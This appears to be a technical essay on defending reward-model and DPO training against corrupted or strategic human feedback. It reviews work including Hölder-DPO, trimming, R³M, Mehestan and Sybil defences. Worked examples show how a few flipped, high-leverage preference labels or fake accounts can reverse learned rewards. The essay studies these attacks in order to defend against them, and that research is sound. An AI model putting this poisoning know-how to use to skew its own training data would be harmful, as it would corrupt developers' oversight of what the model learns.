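The pull that comes from an item's features, and not from its label, is its leverage. It is easiest to see in a regression line through the origin, where the predicted score is a slope times a single feature $x$. Least squares sets the slope to

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\sum_i x_i s_i}{\sum_i x_i^2}$$

Suppose twenty honest raters each give a score of 0.05 to an item whose feature value is 1. The fitted slope is $1/20=0.05$. Then one more rater gives a score of −1 to an item whose feature value is 20. The numerator becomes $1-20=-19$ and the denominator becomes $20+400=420$. One rater in 21 has changed the slope from 0.05 to about −0.045, reversing its sign.

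A cap of −1 to 1 changes none of these scores. An honest score for the last item would have been 1, and the hostile rater reported −1, which is also within the cap. The fitted line doesn't reveal the problem either. It misses every score, honest or hostile, by 0.095, so a Huber loss that limits only larger errors would produce the same line. Minimizing absolute error does no better here, although it gives the highly robust median when all the scores concern one response. With twenty honest raters, every slope from −0.05 to 0.05 fits equally well by that measure. With nineteen, the best slope is −0.05, which is determined by the hostile rater alone.

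The same thing can happen with comparisons. Suppose 100 raters each judge a pair whose responses differ by 1 in some feature, and 60 of them choose the response with more of it. The fitted weight is 0.41. Now add one pair that differs by 20, with its label flipped. If the feature is length in hundreds of words, this pair might set a one-line answer against a 2,000-word essay. Setting the total gradient to zero gives

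$$60-100\,\sigma(\theta)-20\,\sigma(20\,\theta)=0$$

and the solution is $\theta=0$. A single flip has cancelled the preference of 100 raters, and a second one like it would turn the weight negative. Recorded correctly, the same comparison would have changed the weight by less than 0.001, because the model already predicted it almost perfectly.

In a reward model built from a large neural network, $\phi$ corresponds to the internal features that feed the final layer. Networks usually rescale these features, so a ratio as large as the example's 20 to 1 is less likely. But comparisons can also have high leverage because they are rare. If only a few involve a certain topic, they largely determine the rewards for that topic, and an attacker needs to flip only those.

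### Bounded but not redescending influence

The influence function gives a more general view of the same problem. In *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) derive it for DPO and several variants that other researchers designed to cope with wrong labels. They assume that fewer than half of the comparisons have flipped labels. They then ask what happens to a flip's influence as the label becomes less plausible, that is, as the model's reward for the response marked as the loser grows without limit.

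The influence of a flipped label is provably proportional to its average gradient, adjusted for the curvature of the loss. For DPO, the prediction error approaches 1 as the label becomes more clearly wrong. The influence is therefore bounded but not redescending, meaning that it levels off at a fixed value and never returns to zero, even when the flip contradicts an overwhelming preference.

The table shows where the prediction error, or the factor that replaces it, ends up for each loss. In the two variants with a setting $c$, $c$ is the assumed share of wrong labels, here 10%.

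| Loss | Limit for an absurd label | Bounded? | Redescending? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | Yes | No |
| Conservative DPO, *c* = 0.1 | 0.9 | Yes | No |
| Robust DPO, *c* = 0.1 | 1.125 | Yes | No |
| IPO | No limit | No | No |
| Hölder-DPO | 0 | Yes | Yes |

Conservative DPO treats each label as correct with probability $1-c$. With $c = 0.1$, this is the same as capping the labels at 0.1 and 0.9, so it does just as little to limit the effect of an absurd label. Robust DPO reweights the loss so that the effects of random flips at rate $c$ cancel out on average. This requires increasing the influence of every label, including the false ones. That is fine against random mistakes, but not against an attacker who chooses which labels to flip.

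IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared error, which pulls the gap between the two responses toward a fixed target. The pull is proportional to the distance from that target. With $\beta=0.1$, the target for the gap in log-probability ratios is 5, so a label that contradicts a gap of 50 pulls 5.5 times as hard as one that contradicts a gap of 5. Because the labels are only 0 and 1, the unbounded influence comes entirely from the loss, and capping the error would remove it.

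Fujisawa and colleagues also list Dr. DPO, a variant that gives less weight to comparisons with a high loss, as bounded but not redescending. The formula they print, however, seems to make it redescending. Minimizing that loss is the same as maximizing the average of $p^{1/\beta'}$, where $p$ is the predicted chance of the recorded choice and $\beta'$ is a positive setting. A label's influence then contains the factor $p^{1/\beta'}$, which falls to zero as the label becomes implausible.

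All the bounded results assume that the gradient of the language model's log-probability has a length of at most some constant $C$, so the gradients for two responses differ by at most $2C$. In the linear example, this amounts to assuming that no pair has a very large $v$. The theorems therefore limit the effect of an implausible label, but only by assuming that leverage is already limited.

### A loss that ignores implausible labels

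Fujisawa and colleagues propose Hölder-DPO to bring the influence of absurd labels down to zero. Ordinary DPO uses the loss $-\log p$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, so training works hard to accommodate a label that the model considers nearly impossible. Their version replaces it with

$$-(1+\gamma)\,p^{\gamma}+\gamma\,p^{1+\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is a positive number, 2 by default. This loss is nearly flat when $p$ is close to zero, so a small increase in $p$ gains almost nothing. In the influence function, the effect is to multiply the DPO gradient by $p^\gamma$. If the model puts the recorded winner 2 behind, the weight on that label falls from 0.88 to 0.013. If it puts the winner 5 behind, the weight falls from 0.99 to about 0.00004.

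The proof needs several conditions besides the bounded gradient. The model must be able to reproduce the honest preferences exactly, and when it does, the average value of $p^\gamma$ over flipped labels must be negligible. The second condition is reasonable when raters nearly all agree. If 95% of honest raters prefer one response, the model gives a flipped label $p=0.05$, so $p^2$ is 0.0025. If only 60% prefer it, $p=0.4$ and $p^2$ is 0.16, which is not negligible. The guarantee therefore does not cover an attacker who flips labels on pairs where honest raters are divided.

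Hölder-DPO's default setting, $\gamma=2$, also changes what the model learns when raters disagree. The loss is then $-3p^2+2p^3$, and the losses of two opposing labels on the same pair add up to −1 whatever $p$ is, so the labels cancel exactly. If seven of ten raters prefer response A, three of their labels cancel the three dissenting ones, and the other four push the predicted chance that A is preferred toward 100%. DPO would push it toward 70%. Hölder-DPO thus takes a majority vote on each pair, although similar pairs influence one another and training usually stops before the prediction reaches certainty.

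A majority vote protects well against scattered flips, since three false labels out of ten do not change the prediction's target, but poorly against a group that concentrates on one pair or topic. Moving the share from 55% to 45% shifts DPO's target by ten percentage points but completely reverses Hölder-DPO's. Fujisawa and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats the majority opinion as the truth and minority opinions as noise. They consider this reasonable for instruction following but inappropriate where the aim is to represent differing opinions.

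### Capping something other than the label

If the danger comes from pairs with high leverage, a developer can limit their influence before looking at the labels. Yang and colleagues do this by trimming. They score each comparison by $\beta\lVert v\rVert$, the size of the shift that a flip would cause, and discard the $K$ comparisons with the highest scores, where $K$ is an upper limit on the number of flips. Swapping the winner and loser only reverses the sign of $v$, so an attacker can't change these scores by flipping labels.

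Their theorem splits the resulting error in the gradient into the bias from discarding honest data and the effect of any flips that remain. With $N$ comparisons, the remaining flips can shift the average gradient by at most

$$\frac{K\,s_{(K+1)}}{N-K}$$

where $s_{(K+1)}$ is the highest score left after trimming. In the example with 101 comparisons, and with $\beta=1$, the flip on the unusual pair shifted the average gradient by 20/101, or about 0.2. Trimming one comparison removes that pair, and a flip anywhere else can shift the average by at most 0.01. The cost is that the discarded pairs may be honest, and pairs with large differences are often the most informative. A softer version of the method keeps them with reduced weights.

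Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, adapt a rule from Di and colleagues that comes closer to winsorizing, because it limits the influence of a comparison without discarding it. The limit depends on how much the program already knows about the features involved. Suppose it has seen $k-1$ comparisons with feature differences $z_i$ and weights $w_i$. It summarizes them in the matrix

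$$\Sigma_k=\rho I+\kappa\sum_{i<k}w_i z_i z_i^\top$$

where $\rho$ is a small positive number, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\kappa$ is a lower bound on the slope of $\sigma$ over the reward gaps that can occur. The new comparison's uncertainty and weight are

$$u_k=\sqrt{z_k^\top\Sigma_k^{-1}z_k},\qquad w_k=\min\bigl(1,\ \chi/u_k\bigr)$$

The uncertainty $u_k$ is large when earlier comparisons provide little information about the direction $z_k$. The weight $w_k$ stays at 1 while $u_k$ is below the threshold $\chi$, then falls in inverse proportion to $u_k$, so the product $w_k u_k$ never exceeds $\chi$. The program sets the weight before the label arrives, without estimating which labels are false.

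This limits the total damage. A flip changes a label by 1, so its contribution to the equation that determines the estimate is at most $w_i z_i$ in either direction. Each contribution has length at most $w_i u_i\le\chi$ on the scale that $\Sigma_k$ defines, because later comparisons can only reduce the uncertainty in a direction. The contributions of $C$ flips therefore add up to at most $\chi C$. Ni and Lai add this amount to the radius of the region that should contain the true reward weights, along with the usual allowance for sampling error and a small term for $\rho$.

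In the comparison example, suppose this rule gives the unusual pair a weight of 1/20 and leaves the others at 1. The flipped label then has no more influence on the fit than an ordinary comparison, and the fitted weight is 0.36, close to the 0.41 without the attack.

Lowering $\chi$ reduces the attackers' effect but also slows learning from honest feedback, especially on unusual pairs. Di and colleagues make $\chi$ inversely proportional to $C$, which keeps $\chi C$ constant however many flips the program has to withstand. But as $C$ grows, the program gives less weight to unfamiliar comparisons and learns from them more slowly. Both papers assume that the reward is linear in known features of limited size, and that the program chooses what to compare next as it learns. A developer could compute similar weights for a fixed dataset from the final layer of a reward model, but the guarantees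 wouldn't automatically apply, since training changes the features.

An older method, R³M, corrects labels individually. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, add a term $\delta_i$ to each comparison, so that the chance of the recorded choice becomes $\sigma(\Delta_i+\delta_i)$, where $\Delta_i$ is the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. A positive $\delta_i$ explains a surprising label without changing the rewards. To keep most corrections at zero, the loss includes a penalty of $\lambda|\delta_i|$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The best correction for given rewards is

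$$\delta_i=\max\Bigl\{\log\Bigl(\frac1\lambda-1\Bigr)-\Delta_i,\ 0\Bigr\}$$

Substituting this into the gradient shows that whenever the correction is positive, $\Delta_i+\delta_i$ equals $\log(1/\lambda-1)$ and the prediction error is exactly $\lambda$. R³M therefore winsorizes the prediction errors from above, replacing each one greater than $\lambda$ with $\lambda$. The error was already below 1, so the gain is limited. At $\lambda=0.9$ the cap affects only labels that contradict a reward gap of more than 2.2, and it reduces their pull by at most a tenth. At $\lambda=0.3$ it reduces the pull much more, but it also applies to every label on a pair to which the model gives equal rewards. The cap doesn't affect leverage at either setting, because it doesn't change $v$.

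### How the damage grows with the contamination share

Theory can also tell us how much any method could achieve. Di and colleagues measure regret, the total reward that the program loses by not always picking the best response. After $T$ comparisons with $d$ features and at most $C$ flips, their method's regret is of order

$$\frac{d\sqrt{T}+dC}{\kappa}$$

ignoring logarithms. They also prove that in the worst case no algorithm can do better, so a loss proportional to the number of flips is unavoidable. The first term dominates as long as $C$ is below about $\sqrt T$. With 10,000 comparisons that is 100 flips, or 1% of the data, but with a million comparisons it is 1,000 flips, or only 0.1%. If attackers control a fixed share of the labels, the average loss per comparison eventually stops falling.

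The factor $1/\kappa$ can be large because the logistic curve flattens as reward gaps grow, so a small change in the observed shares can mean a large change in the reward. If reward gaps can be as large as 2, $1/\kappa$ is about 10, and if they can reach 4, it is about 57. Ni and Lai's bound on the harm from each flip is higher still when a system aims to avoid rare bad outcomes. For a program that maximizes its average result over the worst 20% of cases, the bound is five times as high as for one that maximizes the plain average.

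These methods need an assumed upper limit on the number of flips, much as winsorizing needs one on the number of bad scores. Di and colleagues show that if there are more flips than this limit, their guarantee becomes trivial because it allows a loss on every comparison.

For a fixed dataset, the outcome depends on how well the comparisons cover the possible features. In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) study several agents with separate preferences. They let an attacker inspect all the data and change a share $\varepsilon$ of it in any way, including the items that raters compare. When the honest data cover every direction well, the loss is nearly proportional to $\varepsilon$. When the data cover only the best behaviour and simple departures from it, the guarantee weakens to order $\sqrt\varepsilon$, which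 they report matches earlier work on a single agent. The constants in both guarantees grow as coverage gets worse.

The better of the two rates matches the rate for averaging scores with thin tails, and the other matches the rate for scores with only a finite variance. Good coverage has the same effect on comparisons as thin tails have on scores, because it leaves few directions in which a handful of labels can decide the result. To reach the better rate, Nika and colleagues estimate rewards with a form of trimming that sets aside the comparisons that fit worst. Two of their three algorithms would take too long to run in practice. They also know of no comparable method for estimating rewards outside generalized linear models, a class that includes the Bradley-Terry model with linear rewards but excludes neural networks.

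Bukharin and colleagues prove a more optimistic bound for R³M. If $s$ of $n$ labels are corrupt and there are $m$ combinations of prompt and response, the squared error of the rewards is of order $(s+m)/n$, so corruption doesn't change the order of the error as long as $s$ is no larger than $m$. But the theorem uses a penalty of $\lambda=1/n$ with a loss averaged over $n$ comparisons, and at that level any correction adds more to the penalty than it takes off the loss. Every correction $\delta_i$ is therefore zero, and the estimate is the ordinary Bradley-Terry one. The theorem shows that a few bad labels do little harm when errors are averaged over the whole dataset, but not that the corrections help. If the share of corrupt labels $s/n$ is fixed, the error again has a floor of order $\sqrt{s/n}$.

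### Where the size of a rating matters again

Capping is useful again when raters also record how strongly they prefer a response and the developer trains on those marks. Suppose ten raters mark their preference between two responses from −4 to 4, and the developer trains the reward gap to match the marks by squared error. If seven raters give 1 and three give −4, the average is −0.5, so the three raters outweigh the seven. Capping the marks at −2 and 2 raises the average to 0.1, and capping them at −1 and 1 raises it to 0.4. The cap at −1 and 1 keeps only the direction of each preference, which turns the marks into plain comparisons. A developer who chooses a cap is choosing how much a strong preference should count, and the three raters may have had a good reason for theirs.

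Capping can matter more if the marks serve as margins, as they did in Llama 2. The loss becomes $-\log\sigma(\Delta-m)$, where $\Delta$ is the reward gap in favour of the chosen response and $m$ is the margin. The prediction error still can't exceed 1, but a large margin keeps it close to 1 until the gap has grown to about that size. If six of ten raters prefer response A and nobody sets a margin, the gap is 0.41. If one of the six sets a margin of 100, the gap rises only to 0.69. If four of them do, it rises to about 50, because the four raters who prefer the other response can at most match their combined pull, which weakens only when the gap is very large. Capping those four margins at 1 would hold the gap to 0.83.

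Some developers might instead multiply each comparison's loss by the strength of the preference. A mark of 4 then counts as four comparisons, and a cap of 2 would halve its weight. A cap also makes sense for reward models that learn directly from scores, especially on an open scale. In all these cases, the cap limits only how far a rating can lie from the others. The rater who gave −1 to the item with feature 20 stayed within the cap, so stopping that kind of attack requires limiting the item's weight.

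## When only a few people rate each item

Winsorizing is better suited to scores than to comparisons, but it needs enough scores to set the caps. The guarantee for the winsorized mean only starts to apply at about 25 raters per response, and most public preference datasets have far fewer.

### How many people judge each item

Many responses have a single rater. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) lists one rater per prompt for HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset, and for PRISM, which has 1,500 raters. According to *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), people in PRISM write their own prompts and score the responses from 1 to 100. As a result, no two people score the same response.

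Other datasets have a handful of raters per item. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports three to five for HelpSteer2, and in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked for the same number for each of more than 40,000 comparisons. MultiPref has four judgments for each of its 10,461 comparisons. *ResponseRank* (2025) trains on only one of the four, chosen at random, to imitate how developers usually collect feedback.

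Zhang and colleagues built the Community Alignment dataset, in which 2,582 prompts have at least 10 raters each. They describe it as the first preference dataset where raters overlap on prompts, although MultiPref and HelpSteer2 already had such overlap. Still, 10 raters per prompt is unusually many.

With one or two scores there is nothing to winsorize. With three or four, replacing one score at each end with its neighbour makes the mean equal to the median. Percentile caps limit an extreme score less. Suppose five raters give 5, 5, 6, 7 and 100. If percentiles are computed by interpolating between neighbouring scores, a common method, the 95th percentile is 81.4. Capping the 100 at 81.4 lowers the mean from 24.6 to 20.9, which is still far above four of the five scores. A 5% cap fully replaces a score only when there are about 20 or more raters.

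In small groups, robust averages can also give a manipulator more influence than the plain mean does. Suppose two honest raters give a response 4 and 8, and a manipulator gives it 10. The manipulator's rating raises the plain mean from 6 to 7.3, but it raises the median, which here equals the winsorized mean, from 6 to 8.

### A limit on what one rater can change

*Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem for content moderation and recommendation, where a site has far more items than its users can score. An attacker can look for an item that no honest person has scored and score it. Every score for that item would then be hostile, so a guarantee that assumes only a small share of scores are hostile would not protect it.

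The researchers instead limit how much each rater can change. Let $V_a(\theta)$ be the aggregate score of item $a$ when the raters' scores are $\theta$, and let $\theta_{-n}$ be the same scores without those of rater $n$. A rule is $L$-Lipschitz resilient if

$$\bigl|V_a(\theta)-V_a(\theta_{-n})\bigr|\le L$$

for every possible set of scores, every rater and every item. An item that nobody has scored needs a default value, which is zero in the rules below.

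The mean fails this test. If a manipulator is the only person to score an item, the mean is whatever number they report, so on an unbounded scale no fixed $L$ can bound their influence. The median fails for the same reason. It can also fail with many raters. If 500 raters give a response 0 and 500 give it 10, one more 10 moves the median to 10.

Allouah and colleagues state that the trimmed and winsorized means fail as well, and that the proof is similar. The item with one rater shows this, since there is no second score to set a cap. Having many raters doesn't always help either. Suppose 900 raters give 0, 100 raters give 1,000, and the developer winsorizes 100 scores at each end. The upper cap is 0, so the winsorized mean is 0. If one more rater gives 1,000, the cap rises to 1,000 and the mean to about 101.

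Fixed caps do pass the test, because with caps at $-c$ and $c$, one rater can change the mean by at most $c$. But to get $L=0.1$, a developer would have to cap every score at −0.1 and 0.1, however many people rated the item. On a scale from −1 to 1, that would remove most of the information in honest raters' scores. Allouah and colleagues propose two rules that loosen as the number of raters grows.

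### The regularized median

The first is the quadratically regularized median:

$$\mathrm{QrMed}_L(\theta)=\arg\min_z\ \frac{z^2}{2L}+\sum_n|z-\theta_n|$$

The sum alone would give the ordinary median. The first term pulls the result toward zero with a force of $z/L$, which grows with distance from zero. Each rater pulls with a force of 1, however far away their score is.

Suppose the only rater is a manipulator who reports 100, and $L=0.1$. For $z$ between 0 and 100, the slope of the expression is $z/0.1-1$, which is zero at $z=0.1$. The manipulator therefore moves the result only from 0 to 0.1.

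The same reasoning proves the general guarantee. Adding a rater changes the slope by at most 1 at any point. The first term makes the slope rise by at least $1/L$ for each unit increase in $z$, so the lowest point moves by at most $L$.

The pull toward zero has little effect when many people rate an item. If 1,000 raters have a median score of 5 and $L=0.1$, the result is the point with about 50 more raters above it than below it, which is close to the median. With a single rater, the rule is a fixed cap at $-L$ and $L$. If every item has only one rater, the cap therefore applies to honest raters and manipulators alike, and a manipulator's capped score counts as much as an honest rater's capped score.

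### A cap that widens with the number of raters

The second rule, the Lipschitz-robustified mean, is closer to ordinary winsorizing. With $n$ raters, the caps are the two ends of the interval

$$\Bigl[\mu-\frac{Ln}{4},\ \mu+\frac{Ln}{4}\Bigr],\qquad \mu=\mathrm{QrMed}_{L/4}(\theta)$$

Removing one rater moves the centre $\mu$ by at most $L/4$ and shrinks the radius by $L/4$. It also leaves one fewer score to average, which changes the mean of the capped scores by at most the width of the interval divided by $n$, or $L/2$. These three amounts add up to $L$.

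The rule returns the plain mean once the interval is wide enough to contain every score. Allouah and colleagues prove that this happens when all scores lie between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$ and there are at least $8\Delta/L$ raters. For scores from −1 to 1 and $L=0.1$, that is 80 raters. One person can then shift the mean by at most 2/80, or 0.025, so the cap is no longer needed.

The table shows both rules with $L=0.1$ when all the raters of an item give the same score.

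| Raters | Regularized median, all give 1 | Robustified mean, all give 1 | Regularized median, all give 100 | Robustified mean, all give 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 80 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 4 |

If five honest raters all give an item 1, it gets the same score as if five manipulators had all given it 100. Both scores stay near zero because too few people rated the item. An item's score therefore depends on how many people rated it as well as on their ratings, which could mislead a reward model if some responses have three raters and others have five.

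A developer can choose a larger $L$ to suit a small group. With five raters and scores from −1 to 1, the regularized median needs $L$ to be at least 0.2 for a unanimous group to reach either end of the scale. At $L=0.2$, adding a fifth rater to four others can change the result by at most 0.2, a modest improvement over the plain mean, where the limit is 0.4.

### Putting raters on the same scale

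Both rules assume that a score means the same thing whoever gives it. This assumption matters more when an item has few raters, because one response may happen to get two harsh raters and another two lenient ones. Allouah and colleagues prove that correcting for this by rescaling each rater's scores in isolation, such as by stretching them to run from 0 to 1, can fail badly even when all raters are honest and agree.

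In the counterexample, each rater scores the two worst items and one better item. Rescaling always gives the better item a score of 1, so all the better items look almost equally good. As the number of items grows, the correlation between the resulting scores and the true scores falls to zero. The proof covers any rescaling and averaging methods that meet a few mild conditions.

Their own algorithm, Mehestan, compares raters on the items they have in common. In the paper's example, four items have true scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2. Half of the raters score the first three items as −3, −2 and 0, and the other half score the last three as 0, 4 and 6. Averaging these raw scores gives −3, −1, 2 and 6, so the gaps between successive items are 2, 3 and 4 instead of 1, 2 and 1.

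Mehestan first rescales each rater's scores to run from 0 to 1. The first group's scores become 0, 1/3 and 1, and the second group's become 0, 2/3 and 1. We write $x_{na}$ for rater $n$'s rescaled score for item $a$.

The next step finds how much to stretch each person's scale. For each pair of raters $n$ and $m$, the algorithm takes the pairs of items that both scored, leaving out any pair to which either gave equal scores, and averages the ratio of their gaps:

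$$s_{nm}=\operatorname*{average}_{a,b}\ \frac{|x_{ma}-x_{mb}|}{|x_{na}-x_{nb}|}$$

The robustified mean then combines these ratios into one factor $s_n$ for each rater. In the example, both groups place items 2 and 3 two thirds of a point apart, so every factor is 1.

The third step finds how far to shift each person's scores. To calculate the shift $\tau_n$ for person $n$, the algorithm averages the difference $s_m x_{ma}-s_n x_{na}$ over the items they share with each other rater $m$, then combines these averages using the robustified mean. The second group scores items 2 and 3 a third of a point lower than the first group, so the first group's scores shift down by 1/6 and the second group's shift up by 1/6.

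Finally, the algorithm takes the regularized median of each item's adjusted scores $s_n x_{na}+\tau_n$. With enough raters, the four results are −1/6, 1/6, 5/6 and 7/6, and the gaps between them have the correct ratio of 1:2:1.

Because raters help to set one another's scales, an attacker could try to shrink an honest person's scale until that person seems to have no preferences. A robust rule at every step prevents this. Each step runs with $L/7$ in place of $L$, so one rater can change an adjusted score by at most $L/7$ through the stretch and $5L/7$ through the shift. The final median adds at most $L/7$, so the total is at most $L$.

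The algorithm provably recovers unanimous preferences if every two raters share at least two items that each of them scored differently, and every item has at least

$$\frac{8}{L}\left(\frac{\text{largest gap between true scores}}{\text{smallest gap between unequal true scores}}\right)^2$$

raters. In the example the ratio of gaps is 4, so with $L=0.1$ the formula requires 1,280 raters per item. Even this may be too low. The proof applies the robustified mean with $L$, while the algorithm uses $L/7$, which would seem to raise the requirement to 8,960.

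These conditions differ greatly from those in preference datasets. In PRISM, no two people rate the same item, so there are no gaps to compare. Mehestan would then leave every factor at 1 and every shift at 0, which is the isolated rescaling that fails in the counterexample.

### Simulated tests

Allouah and colleagues tested Mehestan on simulated data with 150 raters and 300 items. They drew the true scores from a bell curve and gave each rater a random stretch and shift. Each rater scored an item with a fixed probability, called the density, which they varied from 2.5% to 20%. To make the data less even, they then split the raters in half and deleted one group's scores for the best fifth of the items and the other group's scores for the worst fifth. They repeated each test 20 times and measured the correlation between the results and the true scores.

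They compared Mehestan, at $L=0.1$ and with no limit on $L$, to two simpler methods: the plain median, and the median after rescaling each rater's scores separately. The plain median did poorly throughout. With no attackers, Mehestan recovered the true scores at higher densities, which separate rescaling never did. Setting $L=0.1$ reduced accuracy only slightly.

At the lowest densities, however, isolated rescaling beat Mehestan. These densities are the most like preference data, since at 2.5% each item has about four raters. Two raters then have only about a 1.5% chance of sharing two or more items, so Mehestan has little to compare. At a density of 10%, the chance is about 80%.

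A second test, run at a density of 10%, added attackers who all submitted the same random scores and made up as much as 14% of the raters. Mehestan did badly with no limit and better with $L=0.1$. The attackers' share of the scores was larger than their share of the raters, because they scored every item and honest raters scored only about 8% of them. Attackers became the majority on a typical item once they were 7.4% of the raters, and at 14% they supplied two thirds of the scores.

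The good results at $L=0.1$ are hard to reconcile with the published formulas. At a density of 10%, an item has at most about 15 honest raters on average. The regularized median with $L/7$ would then keep the item's score between −0.21 and 0.21. Most of the adjusted scores should be above 0.21, so most items would end up at or near that upper limit. The code may apply $L$ differently from the formulas.

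When the researchers gave the true scores a very heavy-tailed distribution, isolated rescaling performed very poorly because a few extreme items squeezed all the others together. Mehestan was less affected. None of the tests included attackers who concentrated on a few neglected items, which is the threat that motivates the approach. Hijacking one item would barely change a correlation over 300 items.

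### Fake accounts

Lipschitz resilience limits each rater's influence on an item's score to $L$, so a group of $F$ manipulators can still move the score by up to $F\times L$. With $L=0.1$, ten manipulators can move it by a full point. One person could do this by using ten accounts, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. A company that hires its raters can check who they are more easily than a site that anyone can join.

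*Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) adds a defence against fake accounts to the researchers' Mehestan-based system for a website that rates YouTube videos. Users with an email address from an organization that doesn't hand out addresses freely start with a trust score of 1. They can vouch for others, but a user who vouches for $k$ people passes on only $0.8/(5+k)$ of their own trust to each. A user with a trust score of 1 who vouches for 100 fake accounts therefore gives them a total of 0.76. The fake accounts can also vouch for one another, but the researchers prove that all the trust resulting from one user's vouches adds up to at most four times that user's own.

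The system gives even accounts with no trust a small vote, but it caps the total voting weight it grants beyond accounts' trust. The cap for each item is 2 plus a tenth of the combined weight of the trusted users who rated it. When $L=0.1$, untrusted accounts can therefore shift an item's score by at most 0.2 in the final step if no trusted user has rated it, however many untrusted accounts there are. If the trusted users who rated it have a combined weight of 50, the limit is 0.7.

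Hoang and colleagues also changed how Mehestan finds a common scale. The original compares every pair of raters on every pair of items, which was too slow for frequent updates, and most users had rated too few items for useful comparisons. The new version takes its scale from the 100 most active users who have enough trust. Simulations showed the same trade-off as before, with a larger $L$ giving more accurate scores when most users are trustworthy.

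### From item scores to a reward model

Lipschitz resilience protects a table of scores, one for each rated item, but a reward model also generalizes to responses that nobody has rated. Generalization can help when items have few raters. If a thousand people each score a different response about cooking, the model still learns from all thousand scores what people like in such responses.

The reward model can also magnify a small change in scores. Suppose the reward is a slope times one feature, as in the earlier example of leverage, and every rated item has a feature value of 1. Raising each score by the permitted 0.1 raises the slope by 0.1, which raises the prediction for a response with a feature value of 20 by 2. Hoang and colleagues work with separate scores for each item and leave it to future research to make users' preference models generalize.

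## When raters misreport to steer the result

The adversaries considered so far could report anything, whether or not it served a purpose. Many raters who try to influence a model will be easier to predict, because they want a particular result and report whatever brings it closer. A developer can therefore look for a strategyproof rule, under which no rater can get a result they like better by misreporting than by reporting honestly, whatever the others do.

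### Exaggeration under three averages

Suppose five raters score a response from 0 to 10, and each wants the final score to be as close as possible to their own ideal. The ideals are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. The winsorized mean in the table replaces one report at each end.

| Reports | Mean | Winsorized mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5 |
| Rater at 8 reports 10 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5 |
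| Rater at 6 reports 8 | 5.4 | 5.8 | 5 |

When the result is the mean of five ratings, each point of exaggeration moves it by a fifth of a point. The rater at 8 wants a result higher than 5 and can raise it by reporting 10. *Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation* (Louis, Núñez and Xefteris, 2019) quotes Francis Galton's 1907 complaint that averaging gives "voting power to cranks in proportion to their crankiness".

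Winsorizing stops the rater at 8 from moving the result by exaggerating, because the report still counts as 6. But the rater at 6 now sets the upper cap, so that report counts for both of the top two raters. Reporting 8 adds 2 points to each and moves the result from 5.0 to 5.8, very close to this rater's ideal. Under the plain mean, the same rater would have to report 10 to reach 5.8. Fixed caps don't remove the incentive either. With caps at 2 and 8, the rater at 6 can still raise the mean to 5.4 by reporting 8.

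A rater gains much less by misreporting in a large group, because one person can move the cap only as far as the next score. With 100 raters whose scores follow a bell curve and 25 scores replaced at each end, this typically shifts the result by less than 0.01 standard deviations. Several raters who exaggerate together can move the cap further.

With the median, neither rater can gain by misreporting. The rater at 6 wants a result above 5, but any report above 5 leaves the median at 5, and a report below 5 can only lower it. The rater at 5 already gets their ideal result. This argument works whenever preferences are single-peaked, meaning each rater has one ideal result and likes others less the further they lie from it on either side.

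In *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, Moulin (1980) studied rules that ask raters only for their ideal score, treat them alike and never pick a result when another would suit everyone better. He assumed that each rater likes a result less the further it falls from their ideal on either side, and identified all such rules under which no rater can gain by misreporting. Each one adds fixed, invented scores to the real ones and takes the median of the whole list. The winsorized mean is not one of these rules unless it replaces so many scores that it becomes the median.

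A strategyproof rule doesn't necessarily limit extreme raters. If three of the five raters want a 10, they get it by reporting honestly. The rule also gives raters no reason to misreport the score they want, but that score may not be their opinion of the response. Someone who wants a model to praise a certain company wants a 10 for every response that does so, however badly written. The worst-case attackers in the earlier theorems ignore incentives altogether.

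### How people behave when a rule drops extreme scores

Louis and colleagues analyzed trimming when every rater acts strategically. They looked for a strong equilibrium, a set of reports from which no group of raters can deviate and all benefit. In such an equilibrium, every rater except possibly one reports an end of the scale, unless trimming leaves only the median. Raters report the maximum if they want a higher result and the minimum if they want a lower one.

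In one of their examples, rescaled to a 0–10 range, the ideals are 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 6.5 and 8.5. The table adds the winsorized mean, to which the same reasoning applies.

| Method | Result if all are honest | Result if all are strategic |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Winsorized mean, one score replaced at each end | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| Trimmed mean, one score dropped at each end | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Median | 2.5 | 2.5 |

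Under the first three methods, strategic raters report 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10. These scores work like votes for or against, so winsorizing has no more effect here than it does on comparisons.

The researchers then tested the theory on 135 students in Cyprus. Groups of five chose a number from 1 to 100 over about 80 rounds, and each student earned more the closer the result was to their assigned ideal number. Under both the mean and the trimmed mean, most votes were at one end of the scale. The trimmed mean was on average 6.3 points from the result predicted for strategic voting and 9.4 points from the result predicted for honest voting. Students with extreme ideals misreported a little less under the trimmed mean than under the mean, but most students voted close to their ideals only under the median. *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism* (2026) cites an experiment by Puppe and Rollmann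 that also found more sincere voting under the median than under the mean.

The students knew everyone's ideal and watched the votes change in real time. Raters who work alone would find it harder to tell which way to exaggerate and how far.

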